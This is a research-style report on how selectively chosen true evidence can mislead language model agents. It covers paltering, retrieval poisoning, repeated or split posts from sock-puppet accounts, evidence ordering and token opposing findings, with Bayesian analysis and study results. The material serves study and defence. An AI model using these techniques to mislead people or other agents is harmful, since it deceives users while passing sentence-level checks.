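# Adversarial messages that mix supporting and opposing evidence to mislead language model agents

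## What these messages are and which systems they target

A language model agent is a language model that gathers information, reasons over it and reports or acts on its conclusion. It might compare products for a shopper or summarise a day's posts about an accident. It depends on texts by authors it has little information about, and one of them may want it to reach a false conclusion. That author can sometimes mislead the agent by choosing and arranging genuine evidence, without forging anything.

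Suppose that eight trials have tested whether a herbal lozenge shortens colds. Three small trials found that colds ended about a day sooner. The other five, which include the two largest, found no difference. On that record nobody should conclude that the lozenge works, but its manufacturer wants shopping assistants to tell customers that it does. The manufacturer can write up the trials in three ways:

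- State the opposing findings and rebut them. The text reports all eight trials, then points out that participants in two of the five unfavourable ones took half the recommended dose. This is true, and it leaves the other three unexplained.
- Mention the opposing findings only in weak form. The text describes the favourable trials in detail and adds that a study of 40 people saw no clear benefit. That study is the smallest of the five.
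- Omit the opposing findings. The text describes the three favourable trials accurately and stops.

None of these texts contains a false sentence. This report calls them all "mixed-evidence messages", meaning misleading texts, or sets of texts, drawn from evidence on both sides of a claim, with the opposing side stated, weakened or omitted. The "target claim" is the statement the attacker wants accepted, here that the lozenge shortens colds. The "reader model" is the model or agent whose belief the message is meant to change.

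An honest reviewer also rebuts poor studies and leaves out irrelevant ones, so an honest review can look much like an adversarial message. The difference is whether the whole body of evidence supports the conclusion, and someone who sees only the message often cannot tell.

Researchers have no settled name for these messages. Work on persuasion calls a message two-sided if it states opposing arguments, and refutational if it also answers them. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Generative Montage, a procedure that arranges true fragments to suggest a false conclusion. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by where the attacker intervenes: the content itself, the social context around it (comments, accounts, sharing), the evidence a checker consults, or the checking procedure. A mixed-evidence message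 can fall under any of the first three. Studies also differ on whether the evidence is real. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented evidence, such as made-up expert statements, so its results bear only indirectly on the lozenge case.

### Misleading with true statements

People misled each other this way long before language model agents existed. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. In its example, a negotiator is asked about next year's sales at a company whose sales have grown for ten years but which expects a flat year ahead. Predicting growth would be lying by commission, while answering that sales have grown consistently for ten years would be paltering. If the other side says they assume growth will continue and the negotiator does not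 correct them, that is lying by omission.

Under this scheme, the lozenge text that leaves out five trials is paltering, because its writer also uses true statements to shape a belief. Rogers and colleagues reserve "lying by omission" for passive silence.

In their survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% reported paltering in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% reported lying by commission. The survey deserves some caution because Francesca Gino helped collect its data, according to three co-authors on Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about the origin of the paper's data, and other researchers have alleged data fabrication in other papers of hers. The three co-authors also state that she collected no data for the paper's remaining studies. In one of those studies, 550 online participants imagined that they were selling a used car that had twice failed to start,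 and that a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. When participants could choose between the truth and a true but misleading reply about how well the car ran, 71% chose to mislead. When others could choose between the truth and a plain lie, 55% lied, although the lie was more likely to make the sale than the misleading reply (80% against 60%). Participants also rated the palter as more ethical than the lie.

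Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, gives a person an excuse because they said nothing false. It also lets an attacker send an agent a misleading message that passes any check made one sentence at a time.

### How an agent reaches a verdict

An agent retrieves or receives texts, weighs them and reports a verdict. Many systems get these texts through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches passages related to the question from a collection such as a company's files or the open web, and the model answers from those passages. Because the search component passes on only part of the available material, a one-sided document can reach the model without the documents that would contradict it.

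Automated fact-checking works similarly but produces a more formal verdict. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages: choosing a claim worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and, in some systems, writing a justification. The usual verdicts are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". In the lozenge example, an attacker needs the system to answer "supported" when either of the other two verdicts would be more defensible.

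Consumer products do similar work on social media. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites Grok Bot, which searches posts on X and assembles accounts of what is happening there, and Reddit's AI search, which condenses posts and comments into answers. Posts rarely state how they relate to one another, so the system has to infer this.

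Their own experiments simulate such an analyst. The agent first reads a feed of posts without being given a claim to check. It then reports the central claim it infers, whether it judges that claim true, its reasons and its confidence. Once that report is fixed, the researchers show the agent the target claim and ask whether the feed supports it. This order keeps the agent's first report free of any conclusion that the question's wording might suggest.

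### What the attacker controls

In most of this work, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and controls only some of the text the model reads.

The simplest case is a single document, such as a web page that reviews the lozenge trials. Placing misleading documents where a system will retrieve them is called poisoning. Liu and colleagues found 13 attacks of this general kind, which add or alter evidence, and 38 that alter or invent the claim being checked, so attacks on evidence have had less attention.

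An attacker with several accounts can split a story into posts under different names. Each post may then say too little to object to, and a model reading them may treat five names as five independent sources. Hu and colleagues presented their posts under separate simulated identities and kept the intended order and timestamps. Some attackers do not need to write anything. Wei and colleagues cite work in which selected comments by real users, inserted next to a news item, mislead a detector. The share of the feed that the attacker fills also makes a large difference. In the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, the analyst read only posts that the attacker's procedure had composed, which gave the attacker more control than one author would normally have on a busy platform.

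The attacker may also be an agent in a group discussion. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) examines the simplest form of this, in which one agent tries to persuade another. A participant in a discussion can wait for an objection and then answer it, whereas the author of a document has to guess which objections the reader model will find. Stating and rebutting the opposing side therefore probably works best in a discussion, but testing this would require comparing the three kinds of access.

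### How they differ from other attacks

Prompt injection is the best-known way to subvert an agent through text it reads. The attacker plants instructions, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *It's a TRAP! Task-redirecting agent persuasion benchmark for web agents* tested instructions hidden in the elements of web pages, which diverted six models in 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. A mixed-evidence message contains no instructions, so a filter that removes commands from retrieved text won't catch it. The agent continues with its user's task but gets the answer wrong.

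The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* reports the same division under other names. "Content injection" hides commands where people do not look, such as in a page's HTML comments or in image metadata. "Semantic manipulation" skews the agent's reasoning through means such as an authoritative tone. According to one of the study's authors, attackers can chain such traps, so a single page might use both.

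Current models resist false claims fairly well when no evidence is attached. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate false news claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). Without evidence, GPT-5 gave overt falsehoods an average of 1.19 and gave 1.94 to subtler claims that shifted the logic of a true article or dropped key context. Supporting evidence from an earlier generation method made little difference (1.26 and 1.72), but evidence that other models had criticised and rewritten over three rounds raised the averages to 2.86 and 3.91. All of this evidence was fabricated, so the figures do not measure the effect of true but selectively chosen evidence.

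*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) studies persuasion that is closer to bare assertion. A persuader model writes a message to make a listener model replace the correct answer to a factual question with a specified wrong one. The persuader has no body of evidence to select from.

Another family of attacks uses text optimised for its effect on the model, regardless of what it means to a person. In the most extreme versions, a search procedure produces unreadable strings. Milder versions swap or delete letters or substitute look-alike symbols, and Liu and colleagues report in their survey that such edits can corrupt a fact-checking model's representation of the words. Mixed-evidence messages are ordinary prose that misleads through its meaning, so a filter for garbled text will miss them. However, readability alone does not distinguish the two kinds of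 attack, since the survey also describes trigger words that flip a verdict while the sentence stays grammatical.

### Three ways to measure belief

Studies need some way to establish that a message changed what the reader model believes, and they use three.

When an attack targets a verdict, researchers ask the model to accept or reject the target claim and count acceptances. The attack success rate is the share of trials that end as the attacker wishes. Hu and colleagues ran each target claim five times per model, and the proprietary models accepted it in an average of 74.4% of runs. Such rates depend on what counts as success and which answers are available. In the study of persuader and listener models, an attack succeeds only if the listener gives the specified wrong answer, so any other wrong answer is scored as resistance. A model that must choose between true and false cannot express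 doubt. When Hu and colleagues later tested a warning, they also added the answer "uncertain", which they scored as non-acceptance.

Wan and colleagues chose a five-point scale to measure belief because a true-or-false label hides gradual changes. Their main result is that refined evidence raised belief in false claims by 93.0% on average. However, a larger percentage increase does not always mean a higher final score. GPT-5's score for overt falsehoods rose by about 140%, from 1.19 to 2.86, which is still below the midpoint and on the side of doubt. Its score for subtle distortions rose by about 102% and ended near 4, on the side of belief.

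**The probability of the answer token.** A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Researchers who can see these probabilities can compare the weight on TRUE with the weight on FALSE at the point where the answer begins. Hu and colleagues convert the probability *p* of TRUE into log-odds,

log-odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ),

measured in nats. Zero means that the model is evenly balanced, and a probability of 0.9 corresponds to about 2.2 nats. This measure registers changes that a verdict conceals. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.4 nats and leaves the verdict at TRUE, whereas a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 adds only 0.4 nats and reverses it.

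The same gap appears in real data. Hu and colleagues removed the most influential post from each of 223 misleading feeds and, for comparison, a random other post. Removing the influential post lowered the log-odds by 2.73 nats more than removing the random one, a further reduction in the odds by a factor of about 15. Yet it reversed a TRUE verdict in only 15.5% of feeds, compared with 4.8% for the random post. Part of the discrepancy arises because the percentages include feeds that a model had rejected from the start.

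The confidence a model states in words is another separate quantity. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, it is the agent's confidence in the claim it inferred for itself in its first report, which may not be the target claim.

A success rate of 74.4% cannot be ranked against a 93.0% rise in a belief score. The success rate comes from asking whether a feed supports a claim, while the belief score comes from asking how credible a claim is given the evidence. The rise is also relative to a score without evidence, whereas the success rate is a raw total. Hu and colleagues note that this total can include beliefs that the model already held and attributed to the feed.

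All three measures also give the same result whether a model has accepted a well-supported claim or been fooled. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish between the truth of each fragment, the support the fragments provide together (their evidential support), and the agent's acceptance of the target claim. They define an attack as successful when the agent accepts a target claim that the evidence does not establish.

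## What selected evidence is worth

To judge how much confidence in a claim a body of evidence warrants, an agent must estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and how probable it would be if the claim were false.

Real lozenge trials would differ in size and quality, but to keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that each trial favours the lozenge with probability 0.8 if the lozenge shortens colds and 0.2 if it does not. It also assumes that the reader starts out undecided.

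### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. An undecided reader gives the claim odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 0.8 equals odds of 4 to 1.

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a favourable trial it is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and for an unfavourable trial it is 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4. Bayes' theorem tells the reader to multiply:

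odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Three favourable trials therefore raise an undecided reader's odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 64/65, or 98.5%. A reader who takes the text that describes only those three trials at face value would reach this probability.

On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication becomes addition. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good uses the title phrase for the logarithm of the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds. While working with Good on wartime code-breaking at Bletchley, Alan Turing named the weight of a factor of 10 a "ban" and a tenth of that unit a "deciban". Good considers a deciban, a factor of about 5/4, roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. A factor of 4 is about 6 decibans (1.4 nats), so each favourable trial adds about 6 decibans and each unfavourable trial subtracts the same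 amount.

The full lozenge record contains three favourable trials and five unfavourable ones. They total 18 − 30 = −12 decibans, which is odds of 1 to 16, or a probability of about 6%. By leaving out the five unfavourable trials, the manufacturer can raise a trusting reader's estimate from 6% to 98.5%.

Every summary leaves something out, so Good considers a summary sufficient if it carries the same weight of evidence as the full record. "Three of the eight trials were favourable" meets this standard if the trials are equally reliable, because it gives the same −12 decibans as a description of all eight. Without the words "of the eight", the summary would be insufficient because readers couldn't tell how many trials were unfavourable.

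### Three favourable trials out of how many?

Suppose now that the manufacturer shows three favourable trials whenever at least three exist. A reader who knows this policy learns only that at least three trials came out favourable. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often that would happen for a lozenge that works than for one that does not.

If *n* trials exist and each is favourable with probability *p*, the probability that exactly *i* of them are favourable is

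C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*),

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials from *n*. The easiest route to "at least three" is to add up the probabilities of zero, one and two favourable trials and subtract the sum from 1.

Take six trials of a lozenge that does not work, so that *p* = 0.2:

- No favourable trials: 0.8^6 = 0.262.
- One: 6 × 0.2 × 0.8^5 = 0.393.
- Two: 15 × 0.2^2 × 0.8^4 = 0.246.

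These three terms add up to 0.901, so the manufacturer finds at least three favourable trials with probability 0.099. If the lozenge works, *p* is 0.8 and the same three terms are 0.0001, 0.0015 and 0.0154. They add up to 0.017, so the probability of at least three favourable trials is 0.983. The likelihood ratio of the message is 0.983 / 0.099, or about 9.9, and the reader should conclude that the lozenge works with a probability of about 91%.

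The same steps for other numbers of trials give these results:

| Trials that exist | Chance of at least three favourable if the lozenge works | Same chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio of the message | Decibans | Probability the reader should reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 64 | 18 | 98.5% |
| 6 | 0.983 | 0.099 | 9.9 | 10 | 91% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.203 | 4.9 | 7 | 83% |
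| 20 | more than 0.999 | 0.794 | 1.3 | 1 | 56% |

The message is identical in all four rows. When twenty trials exist, the manufacturer can write it nearly always if the lozenge works and 79% of the time if the lozenge is useless. The message then provides about one deciban of evidence that the lozenge works, which is about the smallest amount that Good thought a person could notice.

Good also reports a result of Turing's that shows why it is a mistake to take such a message at face value. If a claim is false, the factor in its favour must average exactly 1 over everything the reader might have observed. The factors for a single trial meet this condition, because a useless lozenge produces a factor of 4 a fifth of the time and a factor of 1/4 otherwise, and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1. The condition fails if a reader assigns a factor of 64 to the three-trial text when twenty trials exist. The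 useless lozenge produces that text 79% of the time, so the reader's factors average at least 0.79 × 64, or about 51.

In practice, the reader rarely knows how many trials exist. Suppose the reader thinks three and twenty are equally likely. The chance of seeing the text is then (0.512 + 1) / 2 = 0.756 if the lozenge works and (0.008 + 0.794) / 2 = 0.401 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 1.9, so the probability that the lozenge works is about 65%. This is well below 77%, the average of 98.5% for three trials and 56% for twenty, because three favourable trials out of three are uncommon, whereas an author with twenty trials can nearly always find three favourable ones. Seeing the text should therefore make the reader suspect that there were more than three trials.

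### Adding a weak opposing finding

Suppose the manufacturer also mentions a small, inconclusive study that counts against the lozenge, with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. The study is separate from the trials in the table, and the manufacturer would have mentioned it in any case. For a reader who takes the text at face value, the odds fall from 64:1 to 32:1, and the probability from 98.5% to 97%.

The manufacturer loses little by including the opposing study if it makes the text look complete. A reader who knows that the manufacturer picked three trials out of twenty should multiply 1.26 by 1/2 to get odds of 0.63 to 1, or about 39%. If the same reader concludes from the opposing study that the manufacturer has shown everything, they will take the trials at face value and stay at 97%. This is a natural inference because honest authors tend to report unfavourable findings, but an attacker can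 exploit it by choosing an unfavourable finding that does little damage.

### What a sceptical reader infers from silence

Two economics papers from 1981 concluded that, under certain conditions, a seller cannot profit by withholding information. One of them, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981), gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may say as little as they like.

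If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and got a better price. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers thus assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller has said, so the seller can do no better than reveal the true number.

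Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman may report any of them or withhold them, but cannot misreport them. The proof uses averages:

1. The salesman can always report everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full data would.
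2. A rational buyer who understands the salesman's strategy does not overestimate quality on average.
3. If some reports left the buyer with too high an estimate and none left the buyer with too low a one, the average would be too high. Every report must therefore lead to the same estimate as the full data.

In the lozenge example, this reasoning can completely cancel the effect of the selection. Suppose a reader knows that there are eight trials and that the manufacturer had room to describe all of them. A manufacturer with four favourable trials would have described four, so when the text describes only three, the reader can infer that the other five were unfavourable. The reader then arrives at 6%, the same as if the text had reported all eight.

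The table gives 83% for the same eight trials because it assumes that the manufacturer stops at three even when more favourable trials exist. A second version of Milgrom's model shows why an author might do this. In it, the buyer can take in only *k* of the *N* observations, and there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable. The buyer assumes that each unreported observation is no better than the worst one reported. If every reported trial is simply "favourable", this assumption doesn't help the buyer judge the remaining trials, so the figures in the table still apply. A tight length limit therefore helps a selective author, because it gives an innocent explanation for the missing trials.

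These results rest on several assumptions, and many of them fail for an agent reading the open web:

- **The author cannot lie, and the reader can check statements at no cost.** Grossman limits his result to statements such as the weight of a diamond, which a third party can easily verify. A seller's promise that a product will make the buyer happy does not qualify.
- **Explaining the evidence costs nothing.** Grossman gives the counterexample of a doctor who could explain his contribution to the study of ulcers only by teaching the patient years of medicine. Silence on such matters is weak evidence of anything bad.
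- **The reader knows that the author has the information.** If the seller might not have counted the apples, silence no longer implies an empty box. A blogger who describes three lozenge trials may not have heard of the others.
- **The reader knows what the author wants.** Buyers know that a salesman wants to sell. A manufacturer's text that looks like an independent review conceals this motive, and with it the reason to be suspicious.
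- **The reader can tell when something is missing.** Milgrom notes that his first model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests treating *N* as a random number that the buyer cannot verify, but does not pursue the idea.

The last assumption matters most for the lozenge. A reader who doesn't know whether there are three trials or twenty can't tell which row of the table applies. An agent that can search a trial register can find out, and this may do more to correct its conclusion than examining the three trials more closely.

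### Whether people draw this inference

People do not reliably treat silence as bad news, even when conditions favour doing so. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which a sender with private information could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were accurate.

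Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld, so the senders were right to expect to benefit from withholding it. An agent that reads a page by an unfamiliar author, answers its user and moves on is closer to a receiver without feedback, though the experiment tested people and is not direct evidence about language models.

A sender in that game can mislead by staying silent, whereas the lozenge manufacturer misleads by choosing what to show. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested the latter situation. Senders tried to influence a receiver with verifiable evidence picked from a larger pool, and the design separated the effect of selecting evidence from that of concealing it. The results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions and suggested that selection, rather than concealment,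 was the main distortion. Checking only whether an author has disclosed enough material could therefore miss most of the problem.

*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a laboratory experiment that bears on the weak opposing finding. Senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one, because they expected receivers to become more suspicious of whatever stayed hidden, especially if a sender disclosed only one of the two. Receivers did not become more suspicious, and they failed to see that a sender's decision to reveal one attribute can carry information about the other. This suggests that readers may fail to ask why an author admitted one weakness and kept quiet about another, but it does not prove that a token admission makes them less suspicious.

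### Repeats of one source

So far, each trial has been a separate piece of evidence, which lets the reader multiply likelihood ratios or add decibans. Good points out that this works only if the pieces are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Otherwise, the reader has to judge each new piece given the pieces already counted.

Suppose three posts describe the same favourable trial. The first has a likelihood ratio of 4. Once the reader has seen it, the other two each have a likelihood ratio of 1, because they would read the same whether or not the lozenge works. The combined ratio is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4, or a probability of 80%. A reader who mistakes the posts for three separate trials reaches 98.5%, and with five posts the same mistake gives 4^5 = 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. An attacker with several accounts can easily add more posts about the same trial.

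Often the reader cannot tell whether a post is a repeat. Suppose each of the two later posts is equally likely to copy the first or describe a new trial. If the lozenge works, a later post is favourable with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the lozenge does not work, the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Each later post then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the three posts together give 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9 to 1, or 90%.

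Separate trials can also depend on one another, for example if they all use the same faulty way of recording when a cold ends. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a shared fault that makes every trial favourable whether or not the lozenge works. The probability of three favourable trials becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.512 = 0.561 if the lozenge works, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.107 if it does not. The likelihood ratio drops from 64 to 5.2, and the probability that the lozenge works drops from 98.5% to 84%.

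More trials of the same kind do not solve this problem. If ten trials exist and all are favourable, the same calculation gives only 66%. This is because even a lozenge that works would rarely produce ten favourable results in a row, so the shared fault becomes the more likely explanation. A trial that measures colds in a different way would be more informative.

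## How language models combine evidence for and against a claim

A reader who follows the odds arithmetic adds the weight of favourable findings, subtracts the weight of unfavourable ones and gives a repeated report no extra weight. Experiments from 2026 compare language models with this standard. The strongest models come close when the prompt explains how the reports depend on one another, but smaller models can be far off.

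### A supporting result and its mirror image

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from published biological data. Each episode states a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 related experimental results and gives the probability that a further, unseen experiment supports the hypothesis.

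To see how models combine opposing results, the researchers took the clearest supporting result in an episode and made an equal and opposite one. For the drug experiments, they reversed the direction of the effect and left its statistical significance unchanged. The model then gave a probability for the claim with no evidence, with the supporting result alone, with the refuting result alone and with both. The researchers showed the pair in both orders and averaged the answers to remove any effect of order.

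If *W* is the change in the model's log-odds compared with no evidence, the measure is

departure from additive updating = | *W*(both) − ( *W*(supporting) + *W*(refuting) ) |.

Suppose the supporting result alone adds 6 decibans to a model's log-odds for the claim, and the refuting result alone removes 5. Under additive updating, the two together should add 1. If they add 4 instead, the model's update differs from that sum by 3 decibans.

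The table shows this departure and the results of a second test, which checked whether a finding counts for more when it comes first. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Model | Departure from additive updating (decibans) | Extra effect of first position (decibans) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.26 (0.01 to 0.75) | −0.03 (−0.29 to 0.23) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.55 (1.27 to 1.85) | −0.27 (−0.37 to −0.18) |
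| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 2.87 (2.58 to 3.16) | 0.20 (0.11 to 0.30) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without reasoning | 7.54 (6.03 to 9.04) | 0.69 (0.21 to 1.18) |

A departure of 7.54 decibans means the model's odds after reading both results differ by a factor of about 5.7 from the odds implied by its responses to each result separately. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference is about 6%.

A low figure shows only that a model is consistent with itself, since even a model that ignored all evidence would get a perfect score of zero. The measure also discards the sign, so it does not show whether the inconsistency favors the supporting or the refuting result.

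Igoe and colleagues therefore checked separately whether each update was the right size. They grouped updates by size and looked at how often the hypotheses in each group turned out to be supported. If a model's updates are the right size, the odds of being supported should be 6 decibans higher for hypotheses that gained 6 decibans than for hypotheses that barely moved. Every model they tested made larger updates than the outcomes justified. Without reasoning, Qwen3's updates were about eight times too large. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did better than that, but worse than a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained for the task.

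GPT-5.6 Sol can thus balance two opposing results almost perfectly and still update too much on a result with no opposing evidence. This is a reason to worry about messages that leave out the results on one side, because the model then has only unopposed results.

A model can also forecast accurately while combining evidence inconsistently. One of the trained versions made the most accurate forecasts of any model in the study, yet it departed from additive updating by 4.16 decibans and had the largest first-position effect, at 1.01. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were more consistent but less accurate. Their forecasts scored no better than a constant forecast of 50%, although they would rank a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three times in four.

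An earlier study, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), reported that all the models it tested made the opposite error and updated too little, although larger pretrained models followed Bayes' rule more closely than smaller ones. These models had not been further trained as assistants, so the two results do not contradict each other.

### Whether order matters

An author who mixes favourable and unfavourable evidence also chooses the order. For the right-hand column of the table, Igoe and colleagues placed one compelling supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten and filled the other places with neutral material. They compared the model's belief when the result came first with its average belief across the three later positions.

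The effects were small. Even the 0.69 decibans for Qwen3 without reasoning would move an undecided reader only from 50% to 54%. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no detectable effect, and Claude Opus 5 gave slightly less weight to a result when it came first.

The other nine results in that test were neutral, whereas a mixed-evidence message contains findings both for and against a claim. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested the effect of order when evidence conflicts, using 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each question comes with about nine paragraphs from the open web, with both sides represented. When four older models read one paragraph for each side, they were more likely to keep their initial answer if the paragraph that agreed with it came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of keeping the answer was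 3.5% higher in that order. An attacker who wants to overturn an answer would therefore be slightly more likely to succeed by opening with the evidence against it.

Order effects are much larger when reports disagree about something that changes over time. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models fictional scenarios with conflicting reports about facts such as where an object is. They varied the time of the reported events separately from the order of the reports in the text. Reversing the text order shifted the choices of Qwen3.5-27B by 43.7 percentage points and those of InternVL3.5-14B by 39.4 points in the opposite direction, so no single arrangement would work against both.

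Among the proprietary models, GPT-6 Sol responded almost entirely to when the events happened (99.8 points) rather than to text order (0.2 points). Text order had a larger effect on Claude Opus 4.7 (2.3 points) and the older GPT-5.4 (13.8 points).

### Many reports from one origin

Naphade also challenged models' initial answers with either up to ten different opposing documents or up to ten paraphrases of a single opposing document. Depending on the model, the different documents overturned the answer in 63% to 68% of cases and the paraphrases in 70% to 77%. All four models changed their answers more often after reading the paraphrases, although these contained only one document's worth of evidence.

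When different documents overturned an answer, it took 1.3 to 1.5 of them on average, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 for paraphrases. For Llama-3.1-70B, different documents were more effective up to about two documents, but paraphrases were more effective in larger numbers.

Naphade interprets this as a tendency to mistake repetition for consensus. That is plausible, but cleaner writing may also account for part of the gap. A language model wrote the paraphrases, while the different documents were paragraphs from web pages, many of them weak.

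The advantage of repetition shrank when the model began with one document on each side. Answers changed much less often, and each additional paraphrase had less effect. Different documents now influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, though the smaller models still responded more to paraphrases in some cases. An attacker who states the opposing case may therefore gain less from repeating their own.

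Splitting a text into several records can have the same effect as repeating it, even though no words are added. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave small open models 160 words from one document, either as one record or as four records of 40 words, and measured how the models divided probability between two prepared answers. Splitting the text raised the share of the answer the text supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging 160 words from four separate sources into one record lowered that share by 9 to 32 points.

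Part of this effect came from formatting, since four records add headers and labels. When the researchers gave both versions the same six slots, the same labels and the same length, the effect fell to between 0.6 and 13.3 points, but it stayed positive in all 16 comparisons and was statistically distinguishable from zero in 12.

They also simulated a marketing campaign for fictional products, in which four records in different genres restated the same three facts from one brief. Giving each record its own slot instead of putting all four in one raised the campaign's share by 27 points for Phi-4-mini, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 10 for Qwen3-4B, but lowered it by 4 for Mistral-7B. An attacker who splits a story into several posts therefore could not count on the same gain from every model. The order of the material could also reverse the effect. When the records came from four independent sources,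 separate slots raised the share for Qwen3-8B by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the other.

Larger models can distinguish a repeat from new evidence if they know where each report originated. Zhang and colleagues tested this step by step. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the model's choices by 2.0 points, having a second speaker pass on the same report changed them by 5.7, and giving the second speaker their own observation changed them by 58.7. This last step changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3.

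The result for GPT-6 Sol did not hold in a second design, which also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence. In that design, independent origins changed the model's choices by only 0.7 points. A model that distinguishes copies from new observations in one setting may not do so in another.

### Double counting measured against exact answers

The experiments show that models respond to repetition, but most do not establish how large the response should be. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, designed a task with a known correct answer. A hidden fact is either true or false, and two sources each issue three reports about it. Each report is correct with probability 0.65. The three reports from one source may err independently, be copies of a single observation, or fall somewhere in between. The prompt includes all the relevant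 probabilities, so a short program can compute the exact answer.

A single report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86. The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports provide when they are independent, when they are copies, and at two levels of dependence in between. Dependence is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source.

| Dependence | Number of independent reports that three agreeing reports are worth | Probability an undecided reader should reach | Number that Claude Haiku 5.5 treated them as worth |
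|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 86% | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 65% | 2.9 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies of a report almost as if they were three separate reports. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave three copies even more weight, equal to 3.4 and 5.5 separate reports respectively. GPT-6 Luna erred in the other direction, returning the starting probability from the prompt in about half of its answers, as if the reports contained no information.

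Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 and 2,975 of 2,976 cases, respectively. They ran with a low level of reasoning, whereas Haiku and Luna ran without any, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference in accuracy comes from the models themselves.

This result depends on information that a real reader seldom has. A product review, for example, does not state how its sources' errors are correlated. In a follow-up with 998 cases, Shao and colleagues replaced the exact dependence figures with descriptions in words. Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 when given the figures. Some of this decline was unavoidable because the exact answer uses the missing numbers. The follow-up was also run on a later date and, for Opus, through a different service.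 It still shows that the near-perfect scores came from a task with fully specified inputs.

Telling models to count each source once, by using only its earliest report, does not fix this for every model. The rule is right when the later reports are copies, and there it reduced Haiku's average squared error by 0.030. When the reports are independent, the rule discards good evidence. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it exactly, which raised their squared error by 0.044.

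### Recognising a conflict and acting on it

An agent could partly protect its user by reporting that its sources disagree. Naphade asked the four models whether a set of documents contained a contradiction and which side each document took. They detected the conflict in at least 89.8% of cases and assigned documents to the correct side in at least 76.2%. Accuracy was especially low when most documents took one side. A message that surrounds one weak opposing finding with favourable ones is unbalanced in the same way.

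These figures come from direct questions about the conflict. They do not show that a model would mention the disagreement when a user asks only whether the lozenge works.

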